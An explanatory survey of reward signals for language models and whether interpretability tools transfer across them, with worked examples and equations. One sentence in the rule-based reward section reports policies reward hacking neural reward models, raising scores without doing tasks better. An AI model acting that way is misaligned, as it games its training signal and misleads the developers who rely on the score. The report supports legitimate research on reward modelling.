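# Do interpretability methods transfer across explicit, implicit and generative reward signals?

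## Five kinds of reward signal and how each encodes a preference

A reward signal is anything that assigns a score or a preference to a language model's response, in training or in evaluation. Developers first train a language model to continue ordinary text, then train it further to make its answers correct, safe or better liked. This further training requires a way to tell a good answer from a worse one. The reward signal can be a neural network that outputs a number, a short computer program, a language model that writes an assessment in words, or a ratio between the probabilities that two models give to the same text.

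Attribution and probing are two of the main methods in interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks. Attribution divides an output among the inputs, components or features that contributed to it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to test whether they carry information about some property. To use these methods, researchers need a definite output to attribute and a definite set of activations to probe. The kinds of reward signal differ in both respects, so the first step is to establish what each kind computes.

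### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer in a stack then takes the vector at each position as input and adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer and position is a hidden state. In a model that generates text from left to right, the hidden state at one position depends only on the tokens up to that position.

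To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a list of numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_M$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. The log-probability is therefore a sum with one term per token.

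### What training does with a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses. The reward signal scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such procedure. For each question, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses, subtracted the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divided the difference by the group's standard deviation. The update made responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

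Most procedures also hold the policy close to a frozen starting copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\pi$ for the policy and $r$ for the reward, the usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where the second term measures how far the policy has drifted and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. A reward signal is also useful without any training of the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

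### The scalar reward head

The classic reward model starts from comparisons. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, then links those choices to a numerical score: the probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the loss

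$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual architecture. A linear layer maps the language model's final hidden state $h$ at the last token of the response to one number, $r = w \cdot h + b$. The weight vector $w$ is the reward direction. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale.

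The same architecture can be trained on other kinds of label, which changes what the score means. DeepSeek-AI trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses and its safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The helpfulness model's score ranks a response against others. When a model is trained on single labels with a binary cross-entropy loss, as models that predict whether an answer is correct commonly are, its score estimates the log-odds that the label applies. The head can also reuse an existing layer. The conventional baseline in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reads its score from the logit of one special vocabulary token, so its weight vector is a row of the matrix that already produces the next-token predictions.

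### The process reward model

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people mark every step of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The model makes its prediction after the last token of each step. With a binary label $\ell_i$ for step $i$ and a predicted probability $p_i$ that the step is correct, the loss over the $K$ steps of a solution is

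$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\ell_i \log p_i + (1-\ell_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

To compare whole solutions, each solution's step scores must be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the model's probability that every step is correct. Lambert lists the mean and the minimum as alternatives. The rule for combining scores is not part of the network, and it can change which of two solutions ranks higher.

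*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of step label. A correctness label records whether the step is right, while a value label records how likely the step is to lead to a right final answer. Developers usually estimate the value by sampling many continuations from the step and counting how many reach the right answer. The two labels can disagree because a policy may often fail after a correct but awkward step and may recover from a wrong one. Two process reward models with the same architecture and loss can therefore predict different things if they are trained on different kinds of label.

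### The implied reward

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on comparisons with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective given above, reward minus a penalty for drift. Its exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

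$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$, which would be very expensive to compute, cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy $\pi_\theta$ itself, in which $\hat r$ stands for the implied reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

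This loss is the scalar head's loss with a different formula for the score. The implied reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Because log-probabilities add over tokens, the reward is a sum of per-token log-ratios, scaled by $\beta$. It measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a response, so it depends on both the policy and the reference model. A response can be very probable under the policy and still have an implied reward near zero if it is just as probable under the reference model.

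The loss falls whenever the gap between the two implied rewards widens, even if both rewards decrease. Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, but lowers the rejected one more. A response that annotators preferred can therefore have a negative implied reward.

### The rule-based reward

When a problem has a checkable answer, a program can score the response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes this reward as an indicator that equals 1 when a verifier returns "correct" and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-AI used such a reward for mathematics, code and logic. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer from a prescribed place, such as a box, and compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, a compiler and test cases check the code. A format reward, with equal weight, checks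 that the reasoning is between the designated tags. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in long training runs, where policies exploited these models to raise the score without doing the task better.

Some rules contain clauses that no simple program can check. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, at OpenAI, wrote a safety policy as a list of yes-or-no propositions, for example that a response contains a short apology or that it uses judgmental language. A language model grades each proposition, and the probabilities it gives to the words "yes" and "no" yield a feature $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1. The total reward is

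$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_{i} w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, and the team fitted the weights $w_i$ to synthetic rankings. For requests that the policy model should refuse outright, the sum ran over 20 features.

The rules are written down and the weights can be inspected, but a neural network, the grader, decides whether each proposition holds. Mean accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% with the smallest grader to 94% with the largest. Explaining this type of reward therefore requires explaining the grader too, which is not true of a test suite.

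### The generative judge

A generative judge is a language model that gives its assessment as text or as the probability of a verdict token. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates probability-based judges from critique-based ones. Many judges have had no special training; a developer prompts a general model with the question, two candidate answers and instructions. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt in which the model must compare the answers, give a brief explanation, and end with a letter for the winner or for a tie.

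Zhang and colleagues trained their judges. In the direct version the model receives a problem, a solution and the question whether the answer is correct, and training on labelled solutions raises the probability of "Yes" or "No" accordingly. The score is the probability of "Yes":

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

with $I$ for the question. In the reasoning version the model first writes a rationale $v$, a step-by-step check of the solution, and the score is the probability of "Yes" given that rationale as well. Different samples of $v$ lead to different scores for the same solution, so the team averaged over 32 of them:

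$$r_{\text{avg}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v^{(k)}, I), \qquad K = 32$$

One of their examples concerns two streaming services that cost \$10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. The solution treats \$10 as the price of the pair, overlooking the word "each", and so arrives at \$8 instead of \$16. A conventional scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning judge wrote out the correct price and then scored it 0.0015. The team picked this example, but the wider results point the same way. On grade-school mathematics, using the reasoning judge to choose among sampled solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

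### One pair of answers, scored five ways

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 6?" and two responses that share their first two steps.

- Answer A: 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 42. 60 + 42 = 102.
- Answer B: 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 42. 60 + 42 = 112.

All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

**Scalar reward head.** Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions and the reward direction is $w = (2, -1)$, with no constant term. If the last hidden state is $(1.2, 0.3)$ for A and $(0.6, 0.5)$ for B, the scores are 2.1 and 0.7. The difference of 1.4 gives A a probability of $\sigma(1.4) \approx 0.80$ of winning a comparison with B. The head contains nothing about arithmetic, so the layers below it have to place right and wrong sums at different points along $w$.

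**Process reward model.** The step scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 for A, and 0.99, 0.98 and 0.10 for B. The first two scores must match in a left-to-right model because the text is the same up to that point. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.92 for A and 0.10 for B. Averaging them instead would still give B 0.69.

**Implied reward.** Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose each final number is a single token with nothing after it. The shared tokens contribute the same log-ratio to both answers, say −0.6, so the whole preference comes from the last token. For "102", the policy's log-probability is −0.1 and the reference model's is −0.5, a log-ratio of +0.4. For "112", the values are −5.0 and −3.0, a log-ratio of −2.0. The implied rewards are $0.1 \times (-0.6 + 0.4) = -0.02$ for A and $0.1 \times (-0.6 - 2.0) = -0.26$ for B. The policy's log-probabilities for the two tokens differ by 4.9, but 2.5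 of that difference is already present in the reference model and so does not contribute to the preference.

**Rule-based reward.** A program extracts the last number and compares it with 102. A gets 1 for accuracy and B gets 0. If both pass a format check worth 1 point, the totals are 2 and 1. B would get 0 for accuracy whether its answer was 112 or 5,000. A rule with graded clauses would make the reward vary more smoothly. With a weight of 2 on "the final sum is right" (graded 0.95 for A and 0.15 for B) and 0.5 on "the response shows its working" (0.97 for both), the totals are about 2.4 and 0.8.

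**Generative judge.** When asked directly, the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for A and 0.35 for B. With three written rationales for each answer, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 for A (average 0.98) and 0.02, 0.05 and 0.80 for B (average 0.29). The 0.80 comes from a rationale that misses the addition error.

| Kind | Score of A | Score of B | Where the preference sits |
|---|---|---|---|
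| Scalar reward head | 2.1 | 0.7 | A weight vector and the hidden states projected onto it |
| Process reward model (product) | 0.92 | 0.10 | Scores at step boundaries and a formula that combines them |
| Implied reward | −0.02 | −0.26 | Differences between two models' token probabilities |
| Rule-based reward (pure code) | 2 | 1 | A program |
| Generative judge (average of three) | 0.98 | 0.29 | A distribution over verdicts, given sampled reasons |

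All five prefer A. The sizes of the gaps are not comparable, since the scores are on different scales.

### Hybrids and overlapping names

Working systems often mix these kinds. Some reward heads output several numbers, such as helpfulness and correctness, and a weighted sum then combines them. If the weights are fixed, the result is again a projection onto a single vector, but if they depend on the prompt, that vector changes from one prompt to the next. Liu and colleagues also describe CLoud, a model that writes a critique and then scores the response with a reward head.

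Process rewards combine just as easily with the other kinds. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers generative process models, which write a critique of each step before scoring it. ImplicitPRM, which Liu and colleagues discuss, uses the log-ratio of two models' probabilities as its reward. It produces a score for each step but needs training labels only for whole responses. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check individual steps, deriving each check from an operation's declared input and output types.

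Rubrics are written lists of criteria that share features with both rule-based and judge-based rewards. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the rubric reward is a weighted sum of scores on the separate criteria. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also allows negative weights for faults and divides the sum by the total positive weight. A rubric whose only criterion is a yes-or-no check for correctness then reduces to the ordinary rule-based reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds executable checkers for hard constraints to the rubric scores. *VTool-R1* (2025) is a borderline case because it uses a language model as a judge only to decide whether a free-form answer matches the known one, which the paper calls a "pseudo rule-based reward".

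One kind of reward signal can also train another. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) was trained by reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward, which checked the structured fields of its output but not its free-form reasoning. For the helpfulness model in *DeepSeek-R1*, a language model judged each pair of responses four times, in randomised order, and its verdicts became the labels for a scalar head. That head's score was then used alongside the rule-based rewards in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

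Researchers often sort reward signals into explicit, implicit and generative ones, but they define these terms differently. Liu and colleagues group explicit heads and DPO's implied reward into one "discriminative" family, because both yield only a number, and contrast them with generative models. Zheng and colleagues use "implicit" for process models that learn without step labels, whatever their architecture. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an implicit reward as one that never appears as a value in training and works by shifting the training data towards better outputs. By that definition, even a scalar head would count as implicit if it were used only to filter data. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists rule-based and process rewards under separate headings but acknowledges that they overlap with the scalar, critique and implicit categories.

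The division between these kinds of signal is not mathematically sharp either. Zheng and colleagues give a common formula for a step score, a softmax over the logits of two tokens, "yes" and "no". The resulting probability of "yes" equals $\sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})$, and each logit is the product of the final hidden state with one row of the output matrix. The score therefore depends on the projection of the hidden state onto the difference between the two rows, which is a weight vector like the reward direction of a scalar head. In this respect, a judge that answers with a single token is closer to a scalar head than to a judge that writes out its reasons first.

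## What it means for an interpretability method to transfer

Researchers built most interpretability tools for models that predict the next token. Whether a tool transfers to a reward signal depends on what the tool computes and what its result can show.

### The tools and what they compute

A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream.

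The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It multiplies the hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ by the output matrix $W_U$, which normally acts only on the final layer's hidden state, to get a full set of logits, $W_U h_\ell$. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that intermediate states may not have the format this matrix expects. The tuned lens corrects for this mismatch by learning, for each layer, a linear map and an offset that bring the layer's prediction as close as possible to the final one.

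Direct attribution splits an output into one term per component. The last hidden state is a sum, $h = \sum_c o_c$, where $o_c$ is what component $c$ added (the token embedding counts as a component). If the output is $u \cdot h$ for a fixed vector $u$, then component $c$ contributes $u \cdot o_c$. The vector $u$ is a row of $W_U$ for a logit and the reward direction for a scalar reward head. The terms sum exactly to the output if one treats the final normalisation step as a fixed rescaling. They exclude any effect a component has by changing the input of later components.

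Gradient attribution estimates how much an output $M$ depends on each activation. It compares a run on a text with a run on an altered version of that text, and multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of the output:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_c}\cdot\big(h_c^{\text{original}} - h_c^{\text{altered}}\big)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. It assumes that $M$ changes linearly between the two runs, so it can miss nonlinear effects and interactions.

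Activation patching measures the effect directly. The researcher runs the model $f$ on a text $x$, overwrites the activations of a set of components $S$ with values $\tilde h_S$ from another run, lets the remaining computation proceed, and records the change:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Ablation is the same operation with zeros or average activations as the replacement. Removing a component tests whether it is necessary for the output, and replacing everything else tests whether it is sufficient. As Nadaf notes in *reward-lens* (2026), preference data suit this method because each pair of chosen and rejected responses supplies the two runs.

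A probe predicts a property $y$ from a hidden state $h$. A linear probe computes $\hat y = g(w \cdot h + b)$, where $g$ turns the result into a probability. It learns $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples while the model stays fixed. A flexible probe can score well by fitting noise, so careful researchers also train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a few active features. It learns a dictionary $D$, usually with several times as many columns as $h$ has dimensions, and an encoder that produces coefficients $z$. The standard version minimises $\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, which keeps $Dz$ close to $h$ and most of $z$ at zero. Researchers then name each feature by inspecting the texts that activate it. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds as a known problem, so a mismatch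 between the dictionaries of two reward models does not by itself show that the models differ.

Attribution and patching both need a specific number $M$ to explain, called the explanation target. For a scalar head, this is the score. For a process reward model, it is the score of one step or of the whole solution. For an implied reward, it is a scaled log-ratio, which involves two networks. For a generative judge, there are several candidates, such as the probability of "Yes". *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected rating, $\sum_r r \cdot p(r)$. A reward computed by a plain program has no activations, so only the policy can be studied.

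### Decodable, influential and used

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three claims. Information is decodable if one can read it from the activations. An activation is influential if changing it changes the output. A model has used information if it relied on it to reach its actual decision. The paper establishes decodability and influence for generative judges but leaves open whether they use the information.

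A probe is a separate classifier, so its accuracy does not show whether the original model uses the information, a gap that Belinkov described in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states this formally: a probe can recover a property even when setting that property to any value leaves the probed model's output unchanged. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds both this gap and its reverse in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object tokens, yet patching those tokens has no effect. In the middle layers, patching them flips the prediction even though probes recover little. These image models have no reward signal, but something similar appears in judges. Across 39 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram found almost no correlation (0.06) between how early in the network a patch could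 flip the verdict and how much a probe improved on that verdict.

One way to connect a probe to behaviour is to delete what it found. Amnesic probing removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's weight vector,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced the method, concluded that ordinary probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. A null result is harder to interpret, because a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network can preserve the behaviour.

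*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can also influence the output without the model normally using it, because an intervention can work through a pathway that is otherwise dormant. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates and the output is the sum of the first and third. The state is (1, 1, 0) when a property is present and (−1, −1, 0) when it is absent. The second coordinate tracks the property but doesn't affect the output, while the third would affect the output but never varies. Patching along the direction (0, 1, 1) from a run with the property into a run without it changes the state to (−1, 0, 1). The output rises from −1 to 0, as if the direction carried the property. But copying both the second and third coordinates gives (−1, 1, 0), which leaves the output at −1.

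*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds effects of this type in unmodified models on natural tasks when researchers train the patching direction to produce a large effect. The edits stay within the normal scale of activations, so checking their size would not reveal the problem. The paper also reports a reply by Wu and colleagues that such effects can still be meaningful. They may be meaningful for controlling a model, but they do not help establish what the model did before anyone intervened.

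*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) sets a higher standard for showing that a model uses a property. The researcher needs a task that can be solved only by using the property, a model that performs the task well, and a drop in performance when an intervention removes the property. For a reward signal, the task would require pairs of responses that differ in nothing else relevant to the score, and such pairs are difficult to write.

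| Tool | What it gives | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, tuned lens, probe | A prediction or property read from a hidden state | Decodable |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features active in a hidden state | Decodable; influential only after an intervention on the feature |
| Direct attribution | A component's direct term in the output | A hypothesis about influence |
| Gradient attribution | An estimate of the patching effect | A hypothesis about influence |
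| Patching, ablation | A measured change in the output | Influential |
| Removing a property on a task that requires it, with a check for dormant pathways | A loss of performance tied to that property | Evidence of use |

Finding that a probe direction is influential does not explain what produces its effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from an influential probe direction and separately tests whether the autoencoder features most closely aligned with it are responsible for that effect.

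### Four senses of transfer

A claim that a method "transfers" to another reward signal can mean any of the following:

- **It runs.** The new system has the parts that the procedure needs.
- **It measures the same quantity.** The number that comes out has the same definition relative to the score.
- **It yields the same finding.** Researchers who apply it to both signals reach the same conclusion.
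- **A fitted object still works.** A probe, direction or feature learned on one signal does its job on another without refitting.

An interpretability method can run on a reward model yet measure something other than what contributes to its score. This can happen with ArmoRM, which has 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt, so it has no single reward direction. Nadaf's software library, which adapts the logit lens and related tools to scalar heads, uses the average of the 19 directions by default. In an invented example, a model has two objectives with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which it weights 0.9 and 0.1 for a mathematics prompt. A component that adds (1, −1) to the hidden state raises the actual score by 0.8, but its contribution measured along the averaged direction, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.

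The substitution also makes the findings harder to compare. Nadaf measured the network depth at which the gap between chosen and rejected responses first reached half its final size. In Skywork, which has an ordinary scalar head, this happened at about 0.90 of the depth in each of four categories. In ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's several objectives, but part of it may come from the averaged direction.

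Findings sometimes agree across kinds of reward signal. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the components of 41 generative judges by direct attribution and by the effect of removing them, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.31, close to the 0.32 for scalar reward models. An earlier figure of 0.97 for the reward models turned out to be an artefact of a random head, which shows that a procedure can easily run without measuring anything of interest.

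Reusing a fitted object, such as a probe, is the most demanding test of transfer. A linear probe has one weight per dimension of the hidden state, so it cannot run on a model of a different width, and two models of equal width may use their dimensions differently. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that bias directions from one judge could shift another judge's score, although each judge encoded the bias in its own coordinates. A probe on lens read-outs, fitted to other judges, raised an unseen judge's accuracy by 0.08 on one benchmark but did not help on two others. Changing the data can also break a probe even when the kind of signal stays the same, as happened when Mukherjee and Sitaram moved one between benchmarks (−0.29). A fair test of transfer between signals must therefore hold the data fixed.

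### The argument for transfer

There is a plausible argument that these difficulties are minor and that methods should carry over in every sense:

1. The different kinds of reward signal start from the same pretrained model.
2. They learn from the same preferences.
3. So they score responses with the same features.
4. So a method that reads those features means the same thing everywhere.

Scalar heads, DPO-trained policies and judges often start from the same pretrained model, but a reward computed by plain code does not. A common starting point makes shared structure more likely than it would be between unrelated models. For models trained independently, Barez and colleagues distinguish two forms of universality. Weak universality is the claim that networks arrive at similar algorithms, and recurring attention patterns and circuits support it. Strong universality is the claim that their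 internal representations also match, and the evidence for it is thinner and more fragile. A fitted probe needs closely matching representations to transfer. Models built from the same pretrained model start with them, but later training can undo the match.

The claim that these systems learn from common preferences is false for most of those in use. Some scalar heads learn from labels on single responses, and process models learn from labels on steps. A general model prompted to act as a judge may never have seen the comparisons used to train the reward model it is studied alongside. Still, researchers can easily make the claim true in an experiment and then test the next step of the argument.

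In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar heads and implied rewards from the same language models, on the same data, with the same loss. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four hand-written responses that agreed were labelled as chosen, and four that disagreed were labelled as rejected. Both kinds of reward ranked every pair of these responses correctly. On paraphrases, the scalar heads still had an accuracy of 1.0, while the implied rewards had an accuracy of about 0.02. Guessing would give 0.5, so the implied rewards had reversed the preference almost completely.

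Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how training changes the two rewards. Training raises a scalar head's score for any response whose hidden state resembles that of a chosen response. Its effect on the implied reward also depends on whether the tokens match, and it can lower the reward of a response that says the same thing in other words. The controlled test used small models and only eight responses, which makes the contrast unusually stark. In more realistic training, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implied rewards again tended to do worse than scalar heads on paraphrased and translated responses, but did as well or better on new subject areas. A judge scored by its probability of "Yes" behaved like the scalar head. So two signals with the same origin and training data do not necessarily score responses with the same features.

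Attribution and patching depend on the output stage as well as on the features, so the last step of the argument fails even if the signals share the same features and differ only in how they read them out. Feldhus and colleagues found such a difference within a single model, Gemma-3-12B, which rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar. They traced both the rating and the yes/no answer to a shared set of components in the middle and later layers, followed by separate components for each format.

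To test this account, Feldhus and colleagues copied the shared components' activations from a run that gave the top rating into a run that would otherwise have given a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, the label flipped to positive in at least 99% of pairs on four of five tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped in 4.2% of pairs on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They attribute such failures to the output components, but grant that the shared activations might be specific to a format in those models. Under either explanation, a feature that determines the verdict in one format may not do so in another.

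### Same rankings, different computation

Suppose two networks score answers to addition problems with two single-digit numbers. Both give 1 to the right answer and 0 to any other, so they rank every pair of answers the same way. One network adds the digits and keeps track of the carry, while the other stores a table of all one hundred sums.

Every tool runs on both networks, and both compute the function to be explained. But ablating the carry in the adding network spoils its scores for all sums above nine, while ablating an entry in the table network spoils one sum. A probe might still find the carry in both. If the table network represents the sizes of the two digits, a linear probe can decode whether they add up to ten or more, even though nothing in that network depends on the answer.

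Anything that follows from the scores alone does carry over. Changing the answer from 12 to 13 has the same effect on both networks' scores, so a method that edits the text and records the score gives the same result for both. With real reward signals, nobody can check that the scores match on every pair. The scorers that Razin and colleagues trained agreed perfectly on the original responses but diverged on the first paraphrases.

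### Same hidden states, different output stages

Razin and colleagues prove a theorem about two scorers that share every hidden state and differ only in how they turn those states into a reward. They freeze the language model and train only the last stage, which is the weight vector for a scalar head and the output matrix for an implied reward. The proof assumes that every response is a single token.

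The scalar head reads the hidden state after the response, $h_{x,y}$. The implied reward depends on the probability of the token $y$, which the model computes from the hidden state before the response, $h_x$. If $\Delta u_y$ is the amount by which training has changed the row of the output matrix for token $y$, the difference between two implied rewards is

$$\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y') = \beta\,(\Delta u_y - \Delta u_{y'}) \cdot h_x$$

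Each training comparison changes only the rows of its own two tokens. If two tokens never occurred in training, their rows never change and their implied rewards tie. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct, so accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 0.5 however long training lasts. The scalar head can still rank those tokens correctly if their hidden states fall on the right sides of the boundary it has learned. Both scorers fit the training data perfectly.

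When two scorers share hidden states, a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on those states is the same for both, so every claim about what can be decoded from them transfers. Claims about influence do not transfer, because patching $h_{x,y}$ can change the scalar score by any amount without changing the implied reward of the token at that position. The model computed that token's probability one position earlier. Ordinary training also changes the hidden states, and then even the probe must be tested again on each scorer.

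## Which parts of a reward the data fix and which are arbitrary

Many different reward functions have the same loss on comparison data, and training settles on one of them for reasons unrelated to the annotators' choices. An attribution that changes between these functions does not describe the preference in the data.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise test for such problems. They model a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns the data it would produce. An application is another function $g$ of the reward, such as the policy that maximises it. The data are sufficient for the application if

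$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

When several reward functions produce the same data, the reward is only partially identifiable. An attribution $g$ that explains the reward is identifiable from the data only if it is the same for all of these functions.

### The prompt-only term

Comparisons fix only the gaps between scores. Adding a quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves those gaps unchanged, so each prompt's zero point is arbitrary. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by such a term, and prove that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the drift penalty. For this reason, the chapter on preference data in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

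Suppose two reward models agree on the score gap between any two responses to the same prompt, but one of them adds 3 points to both scores whenever the prompt contains the word "please". The word doesn't affect which response either model prefers, but attributing the score to prompt tokens gives "please" a large share in one model and none in the other. The attribution is correct, because the model that adds the points does compute a higher score. That would matter to a developer who compares scores across prompts, for example to keep only responses above a fixed threshold.

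Prompt tokens can still have a well-defined effect on the gap. For example, the word "please" might increase a polite answer's lead over a curt one, and $c(x)$ cannot change that. The remedy is to attribute the gap instead of the score, as Nadaf's library does when it reports chosen-minus-rejected differences.

Whether the data fix the scale of the reward depends on what the model assumes about annotators. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two rewards sets the win probability, so doubling every reward would change the predictions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own noise level as well as a mean reward. Multiplying all means and noise levels by the same positive number then leaves every preference probability unchanged. To recover both quantities, the paper adds labels on single responses that record which of two fixed thresholds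 each one clears.

### The offset of the implied reward

DPO sets the missing offset by a formula. For an optimal policy, the implied reward $\hat r$ is the underlying reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, where the normaliser

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

depends only on the prompt. Among all equivalent rewards, it is the one for which $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ averages exactly 1 under the reference model.

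Softmax normalisation selects one reward by convention, just as setting sea level to zero selects one set of heights. The annotators' choices fit the other equivalent rewards equally well, although *LC-ERD* (2026), which reads rewards off a language model's logits, argues that normalisation removes the ambiguity and makes the reward unique. Attributing the implied reward to prompt tokens therefore partly explains the normaliser, which changes with the reference model.

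### How credit can move between tokens

Comparisons leave even more freedom in how a response's reward is divided among its tokens. Let the state $s$ be the prompt and the tokens written so far, $a$ the next token, and $s'$ the state after adding it. Suppose each token earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and the response earns their sum. The value $V(s)$ measures how much reward the optimal policy can still expect from state $s$, after the penalty for drifting from the reference model:

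$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{\,[r(s,a)+V(s')]/\beta}$$

with $V = 0$ once the response has ended. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $e^{[r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)]/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives an identity that appears in Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

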